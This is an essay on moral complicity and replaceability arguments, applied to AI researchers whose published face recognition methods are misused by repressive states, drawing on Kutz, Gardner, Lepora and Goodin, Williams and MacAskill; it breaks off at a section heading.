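# When AI researchers share responsibility for the misuse of general capabilities

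## What it takes to share responsibility for another person's wrong

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, usually by contributing to it. Lawyers and moral philosophers have mostly developed the idea using cases about getaway drivers, arms dealers and wartime collaborators. AI research is a less familiar case of the same problem, because researchers publish methods that strangers can copy and apply in ways the researchers never had in mind.

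The communication scholar Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of a researcher whose better face recognition algorithm contributes to later harm. Suppose she publishes it openly, and a few years later a repressive state builds it into a camera network that it uses to find and jail people who attended a protest. The officials who order and make the arrests are the principal wrongdoers, the people who commit the wrong itself. The researcher has never met them. Does she share responsibility for the arrests, and if so, how much?

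Face recognition is a dual-use technology, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much AI research goes further and produces general capabilities, which are abilities such as recognising objects or writing code that serve a very wide range of tasks. Whether a researcher shares responsibility for the misuse of such work depends heavily on foreseeability, that is, whether a reasonable person in her position could have expected the misuse. She presumably has no shared purpose, which is the extent to which a contributor has the same aim as the principal wrongdoer.

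How much blame the researcher bears for arrests that have already happened is a separate question from how much care she owed before publishing. She could have been careless without any state ever using the algorithm, or taken every reasonable precaution and still seen it misused. Foreseeability connects the two questions, since Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that we should judge a past act only by what the agent could and should have expected at the time. Writing addressed to developers tends to concentrate on care. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that companies building AI for civilian purposes must address four reasonably foreseeable outcomes of its use in conflict. It proposes three linked actions they can take beforehand to reduce or even eliminate their moral responsibility for what follows.

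### Contributing and making a difference

A person causally contributes to an outcome when their action is part of the process that produced it, even if the outcome didn't depend on that action. They make a difference when the outcome would have been different without their action. A person who does one usually does the other. But when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it and so none was necessary, a person can contribute to it without making a difference.

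Brian Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, illustrates this with three attackers who stab one victim. In one version, each wound would have killed on its own. Each attacker can truthfully say that the victim would have died without her blow. If this excuses one of them, it excuses all three, and no one is responsible for the death. In another version, any two wounds are enough to kill and all three attackers strike, so no single blow is necessary or sufficient.

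The researcher may be in a similar position. If the state had several adequate algorithms and ran hers, her algorithm is part of how the arrests came about, even though they would have happened without it. Her replaceability, meaning how similar the result would be if someone else did the work, would be high. Theories of complicity differ over whether that reduces her responsibility.

### Kutz and Lawson: taking part in what others do

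Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, rejects two common-sense assumptions about accountability, which Peter Levine sets out in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. The first is that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to whether it occurred, and the second is that I am accountable only if I could have controlled whether it occurred. Kutz's main case is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 aircraft took part, and 999 would have done the same damage, so any crew member could say that he had changed nothing and controlled nothing. Kutz still holds each of them accountable.

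A participatory intention connects the airman to the firestorm. He intends to do his part of a collective act, and his part is whatever task he ought to perform if the group is to reach its goal. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) treats this intention as a threshold for accountability. Anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form, and the form depends on how the agent, the victims and the onlookers are related to one another. The participant need not be enthusiastic. Lawson explains that Kutz keeps the requirement low to hold accountable people who plead that they were only doing their jobs, and members of criminal organisations that deliberately keep each person's task separate from the rest.

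Of Kutz's own cases, the closest to research is a company that makes land mines, whose employees include a vice-president for sales and a mid-level engineer. The engineer intends and identifies with his work when it is described as producing control modules, but not when it is described as helping to sell mines for use in poor countries' wars. Kutz still considers him accountable, though less so than the vice-president, who cannot do her job without promoting the sale and use of the mines.

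The face recognition researcher has no such employer. She does intend to take part in a collective project, her research field, but jailing protesters is no part of that field's goal. On Kutz's account, then, she is not complicit in the arrests. She would be, like the engineer, if she worked for a firm whose business was selling recognition systems to that state's police, even if she thought only about error rates. An academic and a foreign police force are not a group, so the case also supports a complaint, made in a review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, that Kutz mixes the puzzles of complicity with those of group action too early.

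Lawson wants to extend Kutz's principle for this sort of reason. His example is climate change. Kutz concedes that individual polluters do not intentionally participate in a collective act of pollution, because nobody's goal is a warmer planet. Lawson replies that a person's responsibility should depend on how she ought to understand her own agency, whatever she actually thinks about it. Under his modified principle, a person who knowingly adds to a harm that a group produces together is answerable for what the others do, and how much difference she makes is again irrelevant. He even says that people remain blameworthy when they make no causal contribution, as with someone who sets out to join in a genocide and, despite her best efforts, harms nobody.

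That last step is hard to reconcile with a principle about contributing. The failed killer seems blameworthy because she chose to join the others, which is Kutz's basis for responsibility and has little to do with mere knowledge. A motorist who knew all about emissions but whose car would not start is a much weaker candidate for blame.

If the researcher knows that her paper, together with hundreds of others, contributes to systems that repressive states use against protesters, she shares responsibility under Lawson's principle, but only slightly. This is because he grades blame first by the kind of role a person plays, particularly how closely it commits her to the collective outcome, and then by how much she causes within that role. He also allows that a person's circumstances may justify a remote contribution. If she does not know, the principle does not apply to her. Lawson sees merit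 in extending it to what people ought to know. He declines to do so in the paper because he would then have to say how far people must educate themselves about the remote effects of what they do, which is a large part of the problem for AI researchers.

### Gardner: causing a wrong through another person

John Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that no one can be complicit without making a causal difference. Accomplices are distinct because they make their difference through principals, "by making a difference to the difference that principals make".

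A man who pays a hitman to kill his enemy causes the death through the hitman. He is still not the killer, because on Gardner's analysis killing is causing death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. The same distinction applies to torture. The hitman and the man who pays him each answer for their own acts, and the payer's acts include contributing to the hitman's. The hitman's free choice does not break the causal chain. So the researcher cannot show that she had no part in the arrests simply by pointing out that the officials decided for themselves how to use her algorithm.

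The difficult case for this view is help that was not needed, such as lending tools to a burglar who would have got in without them. Gardner follows English law, under which I am complicit only if my assistance actually assists. *The Contribution of Complicity*, also on English law, describes the required contribution as significant but not necessarily a but-for cause, meaning one without which the crime would not have happened. Gardner explains that by lending the tools I added a burglary I contributed to and subtracted one I did not. I may not treat the two as cancelling out, since I have to justify only the one I added. For the same reason, an arms dealer cannot defend a sale by saying that somebody else would have made it, unless he dealt in arms to stop others from dealing.

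Suppose a lookout watches the street during a burglary without the burglars knowing, and nobody interrupts them. His presence makes it a burglary with a lookout, but it changes nothing about the break-in itself. Either he is no accomplice, which seems wrong, or "making a difference" means little more than having acted. This is a serious objection to any view that requires actual causation.

On Gardner's account, the researcher's responsibility depends on what the state did with her algorithm. If the state used it and it helped, she made a causal contribution and has something to justify. Whether she is also an accomplice is a further question. Gardner sets aside intention and knowledge in the paper, and he holds that at least some questions of justification must be answered before she can be called an accomplice. If the officials downloaded her code but never ran it, she is not complicit,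 however careless she was in releasing it.

### Lepora and Goodin: knowing contribution

Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières and Goodin a philosopher, and their book began from the moral problems of humanitarian work in war zones. Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity:

- a contribution that is neither involuntary nor accidental;
- knowledge, or culpable ignorance, that one's act contributes;
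- knowledge, or culpable ignorance, that the act to which it contributes is wrong.

Someone who contributes to a wrong can share responsibility for it without sharing the wrongdoer's aims or taking part. Critics object that Kutz conflates participating in a project, which a person does from the inside, with contributing to it, which she can do from the outside. For example, someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

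Lepora and Goodin's fullest illustration is a wife who wants psychoactive drugs to keep her husband asleep while she sees her lover, and a doctor who prescribes them. If the doctor is the lover, he shares her purpose. In another version, he does it for a large fee and would be glad if she lost the prescription and had to pay for a second. His purpose then has no overlap with hers, but he is still complicit because he knew what the drugs were for.

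Lepora and Goodin's causal condition is weaker than Gardner's. In their précis of the book, they describe complicity as a secondary contribution "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort". A back-up assassin is needed only if the first assassin's gun jams, but she makes a potentially essential contribution even when the first shot kills, because Lepora and Goodin assess contributions in advance, by what they might lead to. Their condition therefore easily covers the lookout in the street, provided he might have been needed.

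A person who meets the three conditions has "a case to answer", but may have a good answer. Between 1994 and 1996, aid agencies fed and treated Rwandan refugees in camps run by leaders of the armed forces that had carried out the genocide. The agencies knew, or should have known, that those leaders would divert supplies and shelter behind the civilians. Lepora and Goodin judge that the agencies were complicit, but that giving medical help at the height of the cholera epidemic was right.

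The researcher published voluntarily and her algorithm contributed to the wrong, so her complicity depends on knowledge. There is a case for blaming her if she knew that police forces in repressive states adopt published methods, or if she could and should have found out. She is not to blame for a use that nobody could have anticipated, because she could not have been obliged to foresee it.

### The formula and its parts

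Lepora and Goodin turn this into a formula, which the abstract of their book recommends as a "decision heuristic". Reagle renders it as follows, with CB standing for complicit blameworthiness:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

The badness factor (BF) is how morally bad the principal wrongdoing is, regardless of how blameworthy the wrongdoer is as a person. Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who sells an essential bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other uses its bomb on thousands of civilians. Other things being equal, the sale to the second government is worse, even though the scientist did the same thing in both cases.

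The responsibility factor (RF) depends on the extent to which the contributor acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew the principal's act was wrong. If any of these conditions is wholly missing, RF is zero and the contributor bears no blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it.

CF, the contribution factor, has six components in Reagle's list. Centrality is the one that Lepora and Goodin define most exactly. List all the ways in which the wrong might come about and weight each by its probability. Centrality is the share of that total made up by the ways in which the contribution is necessary:

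centrality = (probability of the ways that need the contribution) ÷ (probability of all the ways)

If the state could identify protesters in a hundred equally likely ways, and only one required the researcher's algorithm, her centrality would be 0.01.

Proximity is how close an act is to the wrong in the causal chain. Responsibility is lighter when more choices and chance events must come between the act and the wrong, because the act is less certain to lead to it. Reversibility is whether the act can be undone. A distant act can still carry heavy responsibility if nobody can undo it, and a researcher cannot recall a published algorithm once people have copied it. Temporality is whether the contribution comes before or after the wrong. Approving a wrong after it happens may help to sustain the practice.

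Planning role is whether a person helps to form the wrongful plan or just follows it. Lepora and Goodin give the example of two scientists working on a nuclear weapon. One helps to plan it, while the other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but their roles are very different. Responsiveness is how far a person adjusts what she does to make the plan succeed, rather than doing only what it requires. The face recognition researcher had no part in the state's plan and was not responding to it.

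SP stands for shared purpose, which Lepora and Goodin treat as a matter of degree. A person can act for several purposes at once and share only one of them with the wrongdoer.

Lepora and Goodin state the formula more loosely than Reagle does. At the opening of their chapter on assessing complicity, they call blameworthiness a "function of" badness, responsibility, extent of contribution and extent of shared purpose, with no multiplication or addition signs. Reagle's version agrees with their later argument that there is no blame without responsibility, that there can be blame without shared purpose, and that shared purpose increases blame.

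The formula fits less well in two places. First, it adds SP as a separate term, so a person with CF at zero and SP above zero gets a positive score, whereas Lepora and Goodin hold that an act that could never have any causal effect on the wrong is not complicity. The formula therefore applies only to people who already meet the minimum conditions. Second, it does not multiply the SP term by BF, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much as sharing a torturer's, unless the scale for SP already allows for the difference.

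The researcher can be compared with a consultant who installs the system for the state, knowing what it is for and caring only about the fee.

| | Researcher | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Badness (BF) | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0 |
| Blameworthiness (CB) | 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.005 | 1 × 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.4 |

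The RF of 0.5 represents a researcher who did not know about the misuse but should have had some idea of it. The consultant scores eighty times worse than the researcher, with a factor of two from responsibility and a factor of forty from contribution. These figures only illustrate the formula's structure and are not measurements. The comparison also understates the consultant's wrong, because Reagle classes people who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime as co-principals. Their acts are part of the wrong itself, which is worse than complicity in Lepora and Goodin's scheme.

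The main objection is that the factors have no agreed scale. Lawson, who also believes in degrees of responsibility, denies that such distinctions "can be given a clear numerical value" and would work them out case by case. The choice of scale can also change the ranking. If the researcher is delighted by the arrests and the other numbers stay the same, her score exceeds the indifferent consultant's once SP passes 0.79. Nobody has said what 0.79 of a shared purpose would be, and if the scale for SP stopped at 0.5, her score could never exceed his. Hugo Slim, reviewing *On Complicity and Compromise*, calls the framework "a bit clunky" but expects it to help people think through their predicament. That seems about right. The framework works as a list of questions, with some guidance on which answers reduce the blame to nothing.

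### Why neither intention nor causation is enough

If people were responsible only for wrongs they intended, almost no one in AI research would share responsibility for repression, since hardly any researcher aims at it. The doctor who sold the prescription would not be responsible either. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Bryn Williams-Jones argues that researchers' intentions account for only a narrow part of their responsibility, because risks emerge as research circulates and other people repurpose it. For example, developers built digital contact tracing to support public health during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it raised concerns about long-term surveillance.

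The test also gives researchers a reason not to ask who uses their work, since a researcher who never asks can keep her intentions innocent. Some evidence suggests that this habit is common. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) examined the broader impact statements written for that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A persistent theme was that ethics is the responsibility of practitioners and users, and some statements suggested that researchers often presume general-purpose algorithms to be neutral.

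Causal contribution alone is too broad a test. The arrests also depended on the camera manufacturer, the people whose photographs trained the algorithm, the mathematicians whose methods it uses and the researcher's schoolteachers. If all of them are complicit, the word no longer distinguishes anyone. Gardner faces a similar problem because he believes that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, so even failing to prevent a wrong can be complicity. He limits the consequences by asking who is well placed to intervene, because attention is scarce and people usually do more good by watching their own conduct. Williams-Jones similarly asks who is in a position to notice a risk in research and what they can do once they have noticed it. The researcher probably knows better than the police how her algorithm performs on a crowd filmed from a distance, but she is likely to know much less than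 the camera vendor about who is buying.

Knowledge, including what a person ought to have known, is therefore the most promising filter between the two extremes, but it is harder to say how specific that knowledge must be. Anyone who publishes a general capability knows that somebody will probably misuse it. If knowing that is enough, nearly every researcher passes through the filter, and only the contribution factor is left to distinguish between them. If a researcher must know that a particular police force will use her algorithm against particular protesters, hardly any researcher could be held responsible. Lepora and Goodin's test of what she could and should have found out falls between these two standards, and how strict it is depends on how much inquiry one can fairly ask of a person before she publishes.

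## George the chemist and work that someone else would do anyway

A researcher may know exactly how others will use her work and still defend doing it by arguing that someone else would do it if she refused. Bernard Williams gave a famous example of this kind in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it. The utilitarians they discuss judge an act only by its consequences for everyone's welfare.

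George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits what he can do, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not too keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man of George's age who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist approached George partly because he worries about this man.

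A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he is also troubled that utilitarians find it obvious.

Bernard Williams pairs George with Jim, a visitor on a botanical expedition who walks into the square of a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people. The captain offers to let nineteen of them go if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

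### Integrity as a reason to refuse

Williams argues that utilitarians are committed to a strong doctrine of negative responsibility, under which a person who knowingly lets a worse outcome happen is responsible for it, even if someone else brings it about. On this view, if George refuses the job and his rival speeds up the research, George is responsible for the result. Williams objects that this ignores the other person's role. Pedro has his own intentions, and Jim's refusal would give Pedro an opportunity to act on them but wouldn't make him shoot anyone, so the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

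Williams explains why George may refuse by appealing to integrity, the connection between what a person does and the commitments around which he has built his life. George is committed to opposing chemical weapons. A utilitarian will count that commitment as one source of satisfaction among many and tell him to set it aside if doing so produces a better total. The total depends partly on how zealous the rival is, so what George does with his life would depend partly on another man's enthusiasm. Williams considers it absurd to ask this of someone who takes his convictions seriously.

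Williams doesn't want utilitarians to accommodate George by counting his misery in the job as a reason against taking it. George's bad feelings about the work express his belief that it is wrong, and if he comes to see them as just unpleasant experiences, he has already given up the belief.

Williams says that these considerations do not solve the two dilemmas by themselves. He thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George but probably right about Jim, so he is not giving people a general permission to refuse to take part in harm. He also does not claim that George's refusal would do any good.

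He leaves open why the two cases differ. One possibility he raises is that danger to real people in front of us counts differently from danger to people who are distant, imagined or not yet born. The men against the wall are begging Jim to accept, while nobody is in a position to beg George. AI researchers are usually in George's situation, because the people their work might hurt are far away or not yet identifiable.

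Integrity also gives George a reason to refuse that his rival lacks, since the rival has no objection to chemical weapons and would betray no conviction by working on them. But if the research is wrong, it is presumably at least as wrong for the rival to do it. Integrity may therefore explain why a researcher who objects to the work should turn it down, but it does little to settle whether one who doesn't object shares responsibility for what follows.

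### MacAskill's replaceability argument

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) that people who want to do good should compare what they would do in a job with what would happen if they turned it down. He makes this comparison in four steps, using the example of Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity in the developing world.

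1. Count what Sophie would achieve directly. As a charity worker she saves ten lives a week.
2. Ask what the charity would do without her. Charity jobs are competitive, so it would hire someone else.
3. Estimate what that person would achieve. A slightly less efficient worker saves nine lives a week.
4. Subtract. Sophie makes a difference of 10 − 9 = 1 life a week.

Sophie could instead take a job that pays three times as much and give two-thirds of her income to the best charities she knows of. If she declined that job, someone else would take it but would probably give away very little, so nearly all the good her donations do depends on her. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. If half the good she would have done as a charity worker would happen anyway, giving makes 2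 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much difference as working at the charity.

The subtraction ignores what the person who would have saved nine lives a week does when Sophie takes the job. If he goes to another charity and saves lives there, Sophie's difference is greater than one life a week. MacAskill acknowledges in a note that replacement can be considerably more complex.

MacAskill asks which career Sophie has most altruistic reason to choose. He sets aside what she is obliged to do and does not discuss whom to blame afterwards. These questions can have different answers. Lepora and Goodin, for example, thought that the aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps were right to give medical help during the cholera epidemic but were still complicit.

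### Harmful jobs

The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie's work for an oil company would emit ten tonnes of carbon dioxide. If her replacement would also emit ten, she adds nothing by taking the job, and if he would emit twelve, she prevents two.

MacAskill uses this reasoning to defend some careers he calls "morally controversial", meaning that there is typically a strong reason against them apart from their overall consequences. His examples include jobs with petrochemical companies, jobs in the arms industry and some kinds of financial speculation. He claims that taking such a job and giving generously is often better than giving from a lower-paid job that nobody objects to. He supports this by describing two conditions under which the harm need not count against the job.

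One condition is that none of the supposed victims ends up worse off. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, wherever it comes from. If Sophie causes no more of it than her replacement would, she makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off. MacAskill thinks even the people worst affected by climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. He compares her to Jim, whose victim would have died anyway.

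The other condition is that the worker foresees the harm but does not intend it. MacAskill imagines a trader whose speculation makes the price of wheat less stable, which hurts poor people. Her trades differ from those her replacement would have made, so some people suffer who would otherwise have been fine. If she does less harm overall than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm. MacAskill does not think, for instance, that saving 101 civilians would justify a bombing that killed 100 others.

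An AI researcher would usually have to rely on the condition about intention. Two people who each build a face recognition system will make different choices about data and methods, so their systems will misidentify different faces. Some people wrongly arrested because of one system would have been safe with the other. The researcher is therefore more like the wheat trader than the petroleum engineer, and needs to show that she does less harm than her replacement or produces a much larger benefit.

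MacAskill also addresses integrity. He grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks few people choosing a career are in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against the job in question. Others have misunderstood what their commitment requires, like a climate campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company when her salary could pay for work against climate change. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by staying than he would have by refusing on principle.

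It is hard to see why this reasoning should not apply to George too. If he opposes chemical weapons because he wants there to be fewer of them, he can serve that aim by taking the job and working slowly, and he makes the same mistake as the campaigner by refusing. If he is committed to never making such weapons himself, his refusal is not a mistake. Engels's case doesn't show otherwise, because he was committed to ending capitalism and could pursue that from inside a capitalist firm. A researcher who says she opposes military AI could mean either thing, and should probably work out which before deciding whether to accept a job that involves it.

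MacAskill's other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money he made to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to taking a job because it causes harm must explain why we admire Schindler.

Schindler's inefficiency makes him a poor model for most researchers. AI companies hire people to do the job well, and researchers who say someone else would do it generally intend to do it well. To copy Schindler, a researcher would have to delay or spoil her results without telling her employer, which would be hard to defend outside an emergency as extreme as his. George is more like Schindler, since the older chemist wants him in the job partly because he would be slow.

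### Where the argument has to stop

MacAskill does not extend his defence to what he calls "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard, drug dealer or child trafficker. He says that the moral reasons against these are much stronger, that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and that doing it would discredit the idea of earning money to give away.

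*If you want to do the most good*, a post on Oxford University's practical ethics blog, disputes the last two reasons. It points out that people who do terrible things often think of themselves as good, and that the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres. Reputation does not separate the two groups of careers either, because many people dislike bankers and some communities admire drug dealers. The post concludes that without an independent moral test, people could use replaceability to justify any job, even dropping a nuclear bomb.

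In a comment on the post, Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, while controversial ones do harm indirectly. This makes a hit man's career reprehensible, but it is a lenient test for researchers. George would not gas anyone himself, so his job might count as merely controversial, as might almost any job writing code.

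MacAskill later took a more cautious position. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he co-wrote and 80,000 Hours first published in June 2017, advises that taking a job that does serious direct harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater. It lists weapons development among the jobs that are probably ruled out and treats Schindler as an exception for emergencies. Being replaceable doesn't remove some of the drawbacks it describes, such as damage to a person's reputation and the effect on her character of spending every day among people who behave unethically. As a rough guide, it suggests that the benefits may need to be 100 times larger than the harms to justify breaking a moral rule, though two to five times might be enough when the harm is a side effect. It acknowledges that these figures assume a certainty about benefits and harms that people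 rarely have.

### Would someone else really do it?

Suppose the face recognition researcher gets a job offer from an AI company that she knows sells systems to police forces, some of them in repressive states. She tells herself that the runner-up would do the work if she turned it down.

Benjamin Todd, MacAskill's co-founder, warned against relying on the thought that someone else would do the work anyway in 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). Replaceability means that a person's real impact is smaller than it looks, but it doesn't establish how much smaller. If half of the harm would happen without her, she still adds the other half, which is a lot if the total is large. He also notes that on most non-consequentialist theories it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is about to do so.

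Todd gives several reasons to doubt that the real impact is close to zero. The company might not find anyone else at the same salary. The person it prefers may be much better than the next candidate. And the candidate who loses out will do something else, which also has effects.

His point about ability counts against a talented researcher if her work does harm. Sophie's skill counted in her favour because she was saving lives. If the researcher's system would lead the police to ten protesters a week and the runner-up's to nine, one more protester a week is jailed because she took the job. Her effect also depends on what the runner-up does instead, since he might go to a firm that reads medical scans or to a rival that supplies the same police. Todd recommends asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you. He also apologises that 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's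 direct impact is typically near zero and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

Ben Kuhn, drawing on his experience in software and finance, goes further in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. He says many firms have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone they can find who is good enough. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he does not consider unethical. If you turn down such a firm, it ends up with one person fewer, because it would have hired the next candidate anyway.

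If the AI company hires researchers this way, everyone who passed the interviews already has an offer, so there is no runner-up and the researcher's refusal leaves the company with less talent. But if the company has money for exactly one specialist in face recognition, her original thought that someone else would do the work anyway is much closer to the truth. She may find it hard to tell which is the case, and Kuhn complains more generally that outsiders know very little about how firms make these decisions.

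Kuhn also argues that replacement is only partial in an ordinary labour market. When one more person joins, wages fall slightly, firms hire a few more people and some other workers go elsewhere. Kuhn uses a standard fraction to work out how much of the gain from the new arrival goes to workers. In the same simple model, the fraction also gives the net number of workers added:

net addition = e_d ÷ (e_s + e_d)

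The elasticity of demand, e_d, measures how strongly firms' hiring responds to wages, and the elasticity of supply, e_s, measures how strongly the number of willing workers responds. If the two are equal, each person who joins raises the number employed by half a worker, and each refusal lowers it by the same amount. With a fixed number of posts, e_d is zero and a refusal changes nothing. If a firm hires everyone above a threshold, e_d is infinite and a refusal removes a whole worker.

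In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd puts the usual figure between 0.2 and 0.8. Another commenter, Paul, doubts that thresholds make anyone irreplaceable, because firms lower them when people leave an industry and raise them when people arrive. That seems right over several years, but it is less comforting to someone thinking about what the company will build next year, and a refusal that only delays a capability may still matter. The few senior researchers a company could hardly replace have even less reason to rely on the argument.

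The company itself might be replaceable, which would help the researcher's case. If it falls behind for lack of staff, a competitor may sell the police a similar system. But to rely on this, she would need to know the competitor's plans as well as her employer's, and it would be rash to assume that both support her case.

### The willing queue

The facts would be most favourable to the researcher if a hundred equally able people wanted the post and the company would hire exactly one of them. Whoever took it could truthfully say that somebody else would have done the same work.

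The other ninety-nine people in the queue could also have said that someone else would take the job. If that excuses the person who takes it, it would have excused any of them, and nobody in the queue could be responsible, however bad the job. Lawson's three attackers could each have used the same excuse. Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most of us are disinclined to take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously when we think about particular cases. He added that anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly or entirely on consequences will find the argument very hard to challenge.

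One answer is that each person can truthfully say someone else would do the work only because the others are willing to do it. The researcher is using ninety-nine other people's readiness to do wrong to justify doing it herself. Gardner's arms dealer could not defend his sale this way either. The hundred people in the queue also make a difference as a group, even if none of them does individually, because the company would have no one to build the system if they all refused. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early article defending the argument, concedes that if everyone assumes someone else will do the dirty work, the result can be worse for everyone than an agreement that nobody will do it.

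MacAskill can accept all of this, because he never offered replaceability as an excuse. Sophie joins the oil company because of the good her donations do, and the queue matters only because it means she can do that good with little harm to anyone else. The 80,000 Hours article makes the same point about banking, saying you should not take a harmful job "unless you think you can do something pretty good with it". A researcher who simply wants the salary or finds the problem interesting cannot point to such a benefit, and can say at best that the victims are no worse off than if she had turned the job down.

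The queue is also a problem for Lepora and Goodin's scheme, because it lowers the centrality of whoever takes the job. With a hundred equally likely candidates, her centrality is about 0.01, and a longer queue would lower it further. Other parts of their contribution factor, such as how close she is to the wrong, could make up for this. But if the scheme gives centrality much weight, a person can reduce her share of the blame by choosing a job that many other people want.

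### Whether people blame a replaceable person less

Most people do seem to treat replaceability as relevant when they judge responsibility. The Stanford psychologists Sarah Wu and Tobias Gerstenberg tested this in *If not me, then who?* (2024). In their counterfactual replacement model, an observer imagines that a contributor had been unavailable and works out how likely it is that someone else would have stepped in. If p₁ is the probability that the first possible replacement would have helped, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to n, then

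replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With three possible replacements, replaceability is 0.98 if each would help with probability 0.75, and 0.58 if each would help with probability 0.25. The model predicts that people will hold a contributor less responsible as replaceability rises.

Participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. In each trial they saw who had helped to build a ship and how many others in the village had the same trade. They then rated how responsible each helper was for the ship, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the participants saw a parallel version in which three types of gear made up a machine and spare gears could replace broken ones.

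| Experiment | What varied | Participants | Ratings that a replacement model fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of possible replacements | 100 | 32 of 50 (people), 37 of 50 (gears) |
| 2 | Number and availability of replacements | 100 | 33 of 50 (people), 34 of 50 (gears) |
| 3 | The same, plus the contributor's own availability | 100 | 30 of 50 (people), 37 of 50 (gears) |

In all three experiments, participants gave lower ratings to contributors who were easier to replace, though the effects were small relative to the full scale. In the first, ratings fell most between having no replacement and having one. In the second, a craftsperson's rating averaged 63.3 when the four replacements were probably free and 69.5 when they were probably busy. The third, on Stanford undergraduates, also found higher ratings for contributors who had been more likely to be available themselves, but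 the evidence was clear only for gears.

A sizeable minority of participants ignored whether a helper could be replaced. One explained that the ship needed all three trades, so all three helpers were equally responsible "regardless of how many people were available".

*Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* (2025) corrects Wu and Gerstenberg's report that they had assigned participants at random to the version with people or the version with gears. In each experiment, the first fifty participants got the version with people and the next fifty got the version with gears. The main result doesn't depend on random assignment, because every participant rated some contributors who were easy to replace and others who were not. Comparisons between people and gears are weaker than they first appeared, since the earlier and later participants may have differed in other ways.

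Every ship and every machine in these experiments was a success, so the results do not show that people blame a replaceable wrongdoer less. Wu and Gerstenberg predict that blame would follow the same pattern, and cite earlier work suggesting that it does. In a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, more participants were willing to let a mouse die for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. Traders can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they don't.

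Even a clear finding about how people assign blame wouldn't show whether they are right to assign it that way. Wu and Gerstenberg say that they are modelling causal responsibility, and that moral responsibility also depends on a person's character and state of mind. Their participants rated gears much as they rated carpenters, although a gear can't be morally responsible for anything. The researcher who takes the job with the AI company also knows who its customers are, and the village experiments include nothing comparable.

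People's judgements about responsibility can also conflict with principles they say they accept. Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments* describes research on moral luck, the idea that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. About 90 percent of people polled reject this idea in the abstract, yet luck clearly affects their verdicts about particular cases. Either their principle or their verdicts must be wrong, and we can't tell which from a survey.

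## Parfit's torturers and contributions too small to notice

Several thousand people may work on one large AI model, and almost any of them could leave without changing it much. George could say only that someone else would have taken his job, but a member of such a team can say that the model would turn out about the same even if nobody replaced her. Suppose the face recognition researcher joins the team, and a repressive state later uses the model to find and jail protesters. It may be that every arrest would have happened without her, and each of her colleagues can say the same. Philosophers often call this the problem of many hands.

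### The bandits and the torturers

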